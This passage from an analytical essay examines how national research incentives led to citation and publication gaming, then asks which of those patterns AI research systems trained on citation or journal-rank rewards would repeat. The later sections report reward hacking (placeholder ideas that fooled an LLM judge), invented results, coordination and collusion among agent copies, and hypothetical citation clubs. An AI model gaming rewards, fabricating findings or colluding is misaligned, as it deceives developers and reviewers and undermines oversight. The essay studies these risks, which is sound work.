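| Egypt | Competitive research funding from 2007, and university awards for citations |
| Romania | Payments for indexed articles from 2007, and recruitment by papers and citations after a 2011 law |
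| Thailand | A 2009 programme that chose research universities partly by rankings and impact factors |
| Iran | A 2009 science plan, with papers required for promotion and graduation |
| Italy | Citation thresholds for professors after the 2010 reform |
| Russia | Publication targets and university incentives from 2012 |
| Indonesia | A 2012 law on higher education, and a 2017 index combining papers, citations and the h-index |
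| Ukraine | Indexed articles required for professorships from 2015 |

The evidence is strongest for Indonesia, where the 2017 index affected grants, promotions and salaries. A report cited in the study found that several top scorers had inflated their scores by publishing many papers in weak journals, citing themselves excessively or forming networks whose members cited one another.

The method has a serious weakness for the group as a whole. The researchers searched for policies after they knew which countries were unusual, and they did not review the other 38 in the same detail. Many governments reward publication in some way, and several of the twelve had introduced more than one reform, so a determined search would probably find a plausible policy in almost any country. A better test would have someone classify the policies of all 50 countries without seeing the citation trends.

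Baccini and Petrovich discuss some countries that fund universities partly by citations but have normal trends, including Belgium, Croatia and Sweden. (They also name Bulgaria, but it is not among their 50 countries.) They suggest that incentives change citation habits most when they directly affect a researcher's pay or career. China's cash bonuses directly affected researchers' pay, yet China was not unusual on the narrow count. This may be because most of the bonuses rewarded papers instead of citations. But the Iranian and Ukrainian rules in the table also rewarded papers, so this explanation does not fit all twelve countries.

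The researchers acknowledge that they cannot trace every step by which a policy affects an author's choice of references. Their results are best used to decide which countries to examine more closely.

### Five tests of cause

Timing is the easiest test to apply. A response to a rule should come after its announcement, or at least after people could reasonably expect it, so the early fall in Australia's citation impact is evidence against the payment formula as the cause. The test is weaker for citations, because new citations to older papers change the figures for earlier years, and for reforms that come close together.

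If researchers are gaming an evaluation, those with more to gain from it should respond more strongly. In Italy, self-citation rose most among academics who still needed a qualification. But those academics also tended to be younger and at a busier stage of their careers, so a comparison of groups has to allow for how each group's self-citation would have changed without the evaluation.

A group that did not face the policy's incentive can show what would have happened without the policy, if it had the same growth in money, staff and journals. Government laboratories in Australia partly met these conditions. Another country is a weaker comparison because countries rarely differ in only one policy.

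A cluster of academics just above a citation threshold, with a shortage just below it, is hard to explain except by gaming. Suppose that Italian candidates in one field need 300 citations, and that before the rule about 20 academics fell into each band of ten citations around that number. If 8 have between 290 and 299 after the rule and 32 have between 300 and 309, about 12 people have probably raised their own counts to pass the threshold. Better research would not produce this pattern, because authors can't stop other people from citing them once they pass 300. The count should include everyone eligible, since candidates who wait to apply until they pass the threshold would produce a similar cluster among applicants. Baccini et al. and Abramo et al. compared averages, which can't reveal such a cluster.

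A journal's impact factor counts only citations to its papers from the previous two years. In *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) found that 99.5 percent of the citations from the journal *Optik* to earlier years' papers in the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* were to papers from those two years. Citations made out of ordinary scholarly interest would rarely be so concentrated in the years that count. Clarivate listed the pair for citation stacking, in which one journal's impact factor depends heavily on citations from another.

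Finally, behaviour caused by an incentive should fade when the incentive ends. Output falls after each British deadline, and a reversal like this is good evidence that the rule mattered. Behaviour that persists is only weak evidence that the rule did not matter, because a researcher who has learned to write short papers may continue to do so.

### Spain's bonus and the growth of Spanish science

Spain shows why it matters to have a comparison group not subject to the policy. Its 1989 salary bonus was permanent, and researchers could choose whether to submit their past work for evaluation. Policymakers credited the system with the growth in Spanish papers that followed.

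Jimenez-Contreras, Anegon and Lopez-Cozar (2003), in *The evolution of research activity in Spain*, supported that view. They divided 25 years of growth into three overlapping stages. From 1974 to 1982, Spanish scientists adopted the publishing habits of other industrialised countries. From 1982 to 1991, the government passed new laws, invested in research and created posts. From 1989, the bonus stimulated output further. Their main evidence for the bonus's effect was that output kept growing although the value of research grants had fallen.

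In *Knocking down some Assumptions about the Effects of Evaluation Systems on Publications*, Osuna, Cruz Castro and Sanz Menéndez (2010) tested whether the Spanish bonus had increased publication output by comparing eligible researchers with control groups. Output rose considerably in both. They concluded that the growth could not confidently be attributed to the bonus, and that increased spending, more researchers and the continuing development of Spanish science explained it better.

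The fall in grants doesn't contradict this, because grants are only part of research spending. In the early 1980s, about 70 percent of Spain's research spending went on researchers' salaries. The government could therefore award less in grants while paying more scientists, and more scientists would publish more papers.

The choice of trend matters too. Spain's share of the world's papers was 0.62 percent in 1979, 0.96 in 1984, 1.47 in 1989 and 2.09 in 1994. If the growth of the decade before the bonus had continued in a straight line, the share in 1994 would have been

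$$1.47 + \frac{1.47 - 0.62}{2} = 1.90$$

If it had continued at the same percentage rate, the share would have been

$$1.47 \times \sqrt{\frac{1.47}{0.62}} = 2.26$$

The actual figure lies between the two projections, so the bonus looks like a success compared with the straight line but a disappointment compared with constant percentage growth. The earlier data don't show which trend Spain would have followed without the bonus.

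Osuna and colleagues have the better argument because their use of control groups doesn't depend on choosing a trend. Their comparison may still understate the effect of the bonus, because ineligible researchers could have written papers with eligible ones or published more in the hope of getting a permanent post. But if the bonus was the main cause of the growth, the eligible researchers' output should have grown clearly faster than that of the others.

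### How often screening tools are wrong

Since 2025, researchers have released several tools that search for suspicious journals, authors or universities. The best way to check these tools is to test them on journals, because Clarivate publishes a list of journals whose impact factors it has withheld for unusual citation patterns.

Mohasel Arjomandi used that list to test CIDRE, the best-known open method for finding groups of journals that exchange too many citations. CIDRE found none of the 15 pairs that he could match to open data. It drops a journal unless at least 15 percent of the citations it gives or receives are excessive. *Optik* gave so many citations that only 5.7 percent of them were excessive, so CIDRE dropped it. Its small partner then had no suspicious citations left, although excessive citations from *Optik* had made up 83 percent of those it received. Lowering the threshold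 to 1 percent for journals that give citations did not help, because it created one group of 3,056 journals.

He then looked only at the journal that receives the citations. This version found 12 of the 30 journals that Clarivate had listed for stacking. It also flagged 3.4 percent of all 29,611 journals tested, or about 1,000, so only about one flagged journal in 80 was on the stacking list. Some of the others may have engaged in stacking that Clarivate missed, but the flags are far too unreliable to serve as findings of misconduct. They can still be useful as early warnings. The method flagged *Granular Computing* every year from 2016 to 2020, at least three years before Clarivate listed it.

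Missing data cause other errors. Some publishers do not share their reference lists, so their journals' self-citation shares appear to be zero. When the lists were available, the self-citation share calculated from open data was within ten percentage points of Clarivate's figure for 36 of 50 journals. Extra records can be just as misleading. If counted as citations, automatic records of biodiversity data downloads would have made up 99.8 percent of the 2020 citations to the taxonomy journal *Zootaxa* and given it an apparent impact factor above 600.

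Universities are harder to screen because there is no comparable official list for checking the results. *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) describes a tool that ranks authors whose collaborators form unusually dense groups, and journals whose citations come mostly from the same body of papers. The paper warns that stable laboratory teams and specialised journals can look the same as a citation club. A follow-up test failed to confirm that such insularity indicates an integrity problem, which is a reason for caution about similar country-level measures.

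### The Research Integrity Risk Index

The screening tool for universities that has attracted the most dispute is the Research Integrity Risk Index, or RI², which Meho introduced in 2025. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *University ranking uses indicators linked to scientific misconduct to classify institutions*, it covered 1,500 institutions. The original version combined a university's rate of retracted papers, $r$, with the share of its papers in journals that Scopus or Web of Science had removed, $d$:

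$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} + \frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}\right)$$

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values among the universities. The worst 5 percent receive the label "Red Flag", the next 5 percent "High Risk" and the next 15 percent "Watch List". Among 1,500 universities, about 75 must therefore receive the first label and 375 one of the three, however honest they all are. If every university halved both rates, the labels would stay the same.

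Iqhrammullah, Rampengan and colleagues (2025), in *Flawed Metrics, Damaging Outcomes*, object that nobody had validated the index before it labelled five leading Indonesian universities red flags. Indonesian newspapers repeated the labels without examining the method, which the critics say damaged public trust in the universities. They also argue that a retraction can show that a journal corrects its errors, and that a paper may be sound even if a database later removes its journal.

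The critics' strongest point is the lack of validation. Their argument about retractions is weaker, because Meho had excluded 2,238 retractions that were not the authors' fault, such as those caused by journal errors. Their appeal to the universities' high places in a ranking of research performance is also weak, since universities can raise their output by publishing in journals that the databases later remove. Their proposal to give retractions 70 percent of the weight has no more evidence behind it than the original 50 percent.

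Differences between fields can also make a university look suspicious. In Meho's figures, computer science has 7.6 retractions per 1,000 papers, compared with 2.2 across all fields and 0.2 in the arts and humanities. Without an adjustment for field, a university that published only computer science would have more than three times the average retraction rate even if its rate was typical for the field.

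Scores can change after the research is finished, too. American University of Beirut's *RI²*, a later account of the method, counts 180,000 articles from 2023–2024 in journals that databases have removed, up from 125,465 in Meho's 2025 paper. It also reports that 41 percent of the removed journals it examined ranked in the top half of their field when they were dropped, so authors could not have avoided them all by checking their rank.

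In October 2025 Meho published *From Risk to Resilience*, a guide for universities that want to improve their scores. By then the index also included self-citations, and the guide acknowledged that the index's indicators do not cover every aspect of research integrity. A university can improve its score by supervising its authors more carefully and steering them away from weak journals, but also by discouraging them from asking journals to retract flawed papers.

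## Which of these patterns an AI research system trained on the same signals would repeat

Developers now train AI systems on the same kinds of citation counts and journal rankings that governments use to judge researchers. Some of these systems only predict how well a paper will do. Others propose research ideas or write whole papers, and some developers train them to score higher. Such a system could repeat researchers' gaming, but mainly where its training signal rewards it.

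### Models trained on citations and publication records

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the preprint server arXiv. The papers in each pair came from the same field and year, but one had significantly more citations. The researchers trained a language model to pick that paper from the titles, abstracts and dates. The model had to pick correctly with the papers shown in both orders, so random guessing would succeed about 25 percent of the time. The best version picked correctly for 82.7 percent of test pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training.

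A smaller version of the citation-trained model then served as a reward model, which scores another model's output during training. The second model read a paper and proposed several follow-up ideas, and it earned more reward for ideas that won more comparisons. Three other language models, deciding by majority vote, preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version for 81.5 percent of the papers. But most of this gain did not depend on citations, because the figure was still 73.0 percent when the reward model had no citation training.

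In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) sorted about 100,000 computer science papers into five classes by citations per year. Their reward model chose the right class 48.0 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5. When they trained an idea generator to score well on this model, the share of its ideas that a panel of language models judged impactful rose from 30.66 to 51.66 percent. GPT-4.1 approved 82 percent of the trained generator's ideas and GPT-5.1 only 20 percent, though both shares had risen with training. The researchers did not carry out any of the ideas.

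*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) used journal rank instead of citations. Its models read a short research pitch and predicted which of four journal tiers had published the work. The best accuracy in each field ranged from 55.0 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology, against 25 percent by chance. In management, the best model reached 59.2 percent, and a panel of 48 journal editors and board members reached 41.6 percent. Answers were scored against the journal's tier, so the panel may have judged the ideas well even where it disagreed with the journals. A developer who used such a model as a reward would automate the reliance on journal lists seen in British business schools.

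Other systems write whole papers. The best known is the AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes the manuscript and reviews it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that its second version wrote three manuscripts that entered double-blind review. One scored above the average acceptance threshold for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that the workshop had a lower standard for acceptance than the main conference.

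### What citations reveal about quality

Citations contain information about how researchers value a paper. The citation-trained model of Tong and colleagues also picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5 percent of pairs of ICLR papers, up from 76.8 percent before training. It did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training period. The improvement remained when the researchers compared papers linked to the same academic, so the model had not simply learned to recognise the work of famous people or institutions.

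Other studies found a weaker link between citations and review scores. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising papers, found that human review scores predicted citation counts barely better than always guessing the average. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) trained models directly on review scores, but they identified the higher-scoring of two conference papers only about 60 percent of the time. The tests differ, since predicting an exact count is harder than choosing between two papers, and the 2025 study had little training data. Even so, 88.5 percent is probably near the upper limit of what can be learned from citations.

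Agreement between citations and reviews is also imperfect evidence of quality, because a polished abstract on a popular topic could raise both. Gong and colleagues add that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. *ForeCite* (2025) reports that its model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.826 with actual citation rates and that the model relied heavily on titles and abstracts. This reliance does little harm when the model ranks existing papers. But if a developer used the model's predictions as a reward, a system could raise its score by rewriting the abstract without changing the research.

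### Past records and live scores

A model that learns from past citations also learns from the gamed ones, although mild gaming probably has little effect. Kale and colleagues classify papers by citations per year, so a ten-year-old paper with three citations has 0.3 a year and falls into the lowest class. One self-citation raises it to 0.4 and into the next class. A paper of the same age with 80 citations would need another 70 to move up a class. The extra self-citations of the average Italian professor would therefore mostly affect the labels of rarely cited papers.

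These models also receive only a description of the research, without its reference list, so they can't learn from it that self-citation raises citation counts. They can still associate certain topics and phrases with high counts, including topics where citation clubs were active.

Optimising a live score carries a greater risk, because the system can discover tricks that no researcher has used. AI models often find such loopholes in their training rewards. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained an idea generator using a language model as a judge, which checked whether each idea matched the method of a real paper. The generator learned to write ideas that were too long or too vague, as well as placeholders such as "... the answer part ...". The judge filled in the missing idea from the real abstract, which it had been given, and gave full reward for the match.

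The researchers tried more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions before replacing the judge with a panel of models that debated each idea. On 177 examples labelled by experts, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward rose from 85 to 100 percent. But the examples came from earlier training runs, so the result can't show that the panel would catch a new trick.

An AI research system could also raise its score by inventing results. In one sample output, the generator trained by Kale and colleagues described an untested method for detecting fake faces and claimed "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets". The researchers present this output as an example of a better idea. One example can't show how often the system invents results, but the judges evidently did not reject the idea for making the claim. Automated reviewers of full papers have the same weakness.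 *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and AI review systems accepted up to 82 percent of them.

### Which patterns the signals would reward

A system repeats a form of gaming most readily if its signal pays for it, the system can do it and nothing penalises it. The table gives a verdict for each pattern and the kind of evidence behind it:

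| Pattern | Signal that pays for it | Can the system do it? | Possible penalty | Verdict and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing and volume | Number of papers or total citations | Yes, very cheaply | Submission limits | Likely (simulation and inference) |
| Easier journals | Number of papers | Yes, by resubmitting | Weights for journals | Likely (inference) |
| Self-citation | Live citation count | Yes | Excluding self-citations | Likely only if it pays (inference) |
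| Citation clubs among copies | Live citation count | Yes | Discounting citations between copies | Likely only if it pays (inference) |
| Safe and fashionable topics | Acceptance or citations | Yes, even without training for it | Rewards for novelty | Very likely (experiments) |
| Deadline timing | Any score with a cut-off date | Yes | Later measurement | Possible (inference) |
| Selective submission | Acceptance rate or best result | Yes | Counting every attempt | Likely (inference) |
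| Bought authorship or affiliation | Scores that use names | Only with human help | Hiding names | Unlikely without human help (inference) |

### More papers in easier journals

*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites an estimate that a paper by the AI Scientist costs $15. If journals accepted only one such paper in twenty, each accepted paper would cost $300 before fees. South African universities received about $7,700 per article. Splitting a study into several papers also takes an AI system almost none of the writing effort it takes a person.

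An AI research system's incentive to split one idea into several papers depends on how the developer adds up the scores. If a reward model scores one idea at a time, the system has no reason to split it, since three thin ideas would probably each score lower than one good one. A system that earns a reward for every accepted paper has the same incentive to split its work as Australian universities had in the 1990s, when their funding depended partly on publication counts.

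*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated research communities of language-model agents, which chose real arXiv papers to submit instead of writing their own. Allowing two papers per project instead of one raised the number of accepted papers by 63 to 69 percent. The range of topics and the share of papers that anyone cited hardly improved, and more agents ran out of resources and dropped out. This is experimental evidence that agents use a higher limit, but these agents could not split one study into several papers, so the verdict on slicing remains an inference.

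People already mass-produce papers from public health data, possibly with help from AI, though the growth in these papers doesn't show how many were written with it. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) examined papers based on NHANES, a large American health survey, and found many that linked a single factor to a single disease where several factors should have been studied together. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* suggests that some groups test every combination of variables. A dataset with 100 possible causes and 20 diseases offers 2,000 combinations, and about 100 of them would pass the usual 5 percent test of significance even if none of the links were real. An AI agent rewarded for each paper could work through the whole list.

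*More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals. The *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* are meant partly to keep out papers from commercial paper mills. Since October 2025, arXiv has required proof of peer-reviewed acceptance for reviews and position papers in computer science, according to Data & Society (2025). Ars Technica (2026) reports that arXiv will also ban people for a year if they submit inappropriate AI-produced content, such as invented references. These rules should catch careless work, but a thin research paper with real data and correct references would pass.

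A system rewarded for each paper would also have the same reason as the Kazakh doctoral student to look for the easiest journal that counts. In one of Jin and colleagues' simulations, agents resubmitted 84 percent of rejected papers instead of abandoning them. *preprint servers of AI generated papers* lists several new outlets for AI-written work, including one that charges $19 per submission. These outlets help a system only if its developer counts papers published in them, and weighting journals as Norway did would make the easiest ones less attractive.

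### Self-citation and clubs among copies

Language models don't seem to cite themselves much when nothing rewards it. In Jin and colleagues' largest simulations, 308 of 75,661 citations (0.41 percent) were self-citations, compared with 11 percent among human authors in a Norwegian study. The comparison is rough because the agents' own papers were a small part of the literature they could cite. Nobody had trained the agents to collect citations, either, so the result doesn't show what they would learn to do if citation counts were rewarded.

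The same caution applies to citation clubs. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to replace them. The human authors often cited people close to them in the co-author network, while the models chose more distant ones. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly added model-written papers to a pool from which models chose references. In the last round, the models cited the original human papers 63 percent of the time when they saw them, and cited the model-written ones about as often as chance would predict. Models do not seem to favour machine-written papers by default.

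With a live count, however, a citation club would be cheap. Suppose a system writes 50 papers, then another 50 that each cite all of the first 50. Each early paper now has 50 citations, which gives the system an h-index of 50. At $15 a paper, this costs $1,500, provided an indexed journal accepts the papers. Copies of the model could sign under different names to get past a check for self-citation.

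Copies of an AI research system could also coordinate without being told to. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation turned a shared software store into a message board and used it to organise an attack on another company. It also cites simulated markets in which severe collusion among language models fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent under enforced rules. Telling the models not to collude did not reliably help. Neither case involved citations, so it is still an inference that copies would form a citation club.

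A developer could discount all citations between copies of one model, but this would remove some honest citations. *AgentRxiv* (2025) gave agents a shared server for their reports and found that agents with access to their earlier research performed better, so they had good reason to cite it. Copies also tend to choose the same references, so a tool that detects citation clubs could flag them even if they had never coordinated.

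### Safe and fashionable topics

The evidence is strongest for a preference for established work, which appears even in models not trained on citation counts. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), Algaba and colleagues (2025) found that language models asked for a reference list strongly favoured highly cited papers, recent work, short titles and prestigious journals. The models exaggerated a bias that human authors already have. Liu and colleagues found that models also preferred popular papers, but older ones, and made fewer critical citations than human authors did. The findings on age may differ because Algaba's models wrote reference lists, while Liu's replaced single citations in existing sentences.

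Alemohammad and colleagues tested whether fame alone explains this. They took 120 real papers on one machine-learning topic, invented new author names, changed the dates, and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models from three companies each saw random sets of 30 papers and could cite at most ten. The most cited tenth of the papers received between 23 and 30 percent of all citations, compared with 15.6 percent if the models had chosen at random. The models tended to cite the same papers, and they cited work on core methods more often than applied work. Even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess over chance.

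Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no detectable shared preference. One of the eight did most of their work, so the comparison is less certain than the finding about the models. But it suggests that replacing many authors with a few models would narrow the range of papers that receive attention, even if every reference were real and relevant.

Models also tend to repeat one another's ideas. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which about 95 percent of 4,000 machine-generated research ideas were duplicates. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop standard but rated their novelty and generality low.

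Acceptance and citations would push a system in somewhat different directions. In Jin and colleagues' simulation, papers closest to an agent's recent work had an acceptance rate of 48.0 percent, and those farthest from it 21.8 percent. Once accepted, however, the distant papers received 1.98 citations each in three years and the close ones 0.95. The average number of citations per submission was therefore

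$$0.480 \times 0.95 = 0.46 \qquad\qquad 0.218 \times 1.98 = 0.43$$

for close and distant papers. A system rewarded for acceptance would stay close to what it knows, while one rewarded for citations would have little reason to prefer either. This result comes from simulated reviewers and may not hold for human ones.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that AI use was also associated with a narrower collective range of topics. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations, which may be partly because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. The study links the narrowing to a shift towards fields with plenty of data, which could happen without any pressure from metrics.

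*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, which is a reason not to assume that AI makes individual papers more routine. This may be compatible with the narrowing, since each paper can combine ideas in an unusual way while most of them address the same few subjects.

### Deadlines, selection and borrowed names

An AI system can write at any time of year, so it doesn't need to rush before a deadline as a British department does. The nearest equivalent is the date on which its developer measures success. Suppose one paper gains 30 citations in its first two years and then none, while another gains 10 in its first five years and 190 in the next five. On the citations-per-year measure that Kale and colleagues used, the first scores 15 after two years and the second scores 2 after five. After ten years, the first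 has fallen to 3 and the second has risen to 20. A system trained on early citations would learn to prefer the first kind of paper. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their signal can miss papers whose influence comes late. None of these experiments tested the effect of moving the cut-off date.

Selective submission would be much easier for an AI system than for a university, which has a limited number of papers to choose from. If each manuscript has a 5 percent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is

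$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

A developer who reports only the accepted paper makes the system look far better than it is. Choosing among attempts is already common and can be legitimate. Salimi and colleagues, for example, had their model produce ten ideas for each question and select the one it considered most novel. The remedy is to record every attempt. Asaria and colleagues built a research community for AI agents in which a central library keeps every funded project and labs don't lose funding for negative results. A developer can enforce such a rule more easily than a ministry because the system's logs include the failures.

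Author names and affiliations can raise a paper's score if the scoring model is given them. *LLM4Impact* (2026) describes a citation predictor that uses the journal, institution, authors and references as well as the text. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites an experiment in which AI reviewers were more likely to reject identical papers from less prestigious institutions. In Jin and colleagues' tests, however, revealing the first author's institution and an invented name raised scores by less than 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

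An AI system can't take a second job in Saudi Arabia, but its operator could add a well-known co-author. The system could also invent one if nobody checks. The experiments show that names can influence scores, but it is an inference that a system would learn to exploit this. Tong and colleagues and Gong and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the names from their models.

### Where the comparison fails

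Unlike an Italian academic, a model can't gain a promotion from extra citations. Its incentive comes from training, or from an operator who keeps the outputs that score best. But the people who run it still have careers to advance, and a university that wants to rise in a ranking could use even a well-behaved system to produce thin papers with much less effort than before.

Developers can also change a reward much faster than governments. Australia paid universities by the paper for 22 years, whereas Salimi and colleagues revised their judge dozens of times in one project. Speed helps only if developers notice the problem. Salimi and colleagues found the placeholder trick by reading the outputs, since the score looked fine.

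The largest advantage is that developers can test causes directly. They can train two copies of the same model with different rewards and compare them, as Tong and colleagues did with and without citation training, whereas nobody could give citation thresholds to only half of Italy's professors. Tong and colleagues compared only how other models judged the ideas, but the same design could measure whether a citation reward makes a system cite its own papers more often or split its studies into more papers.
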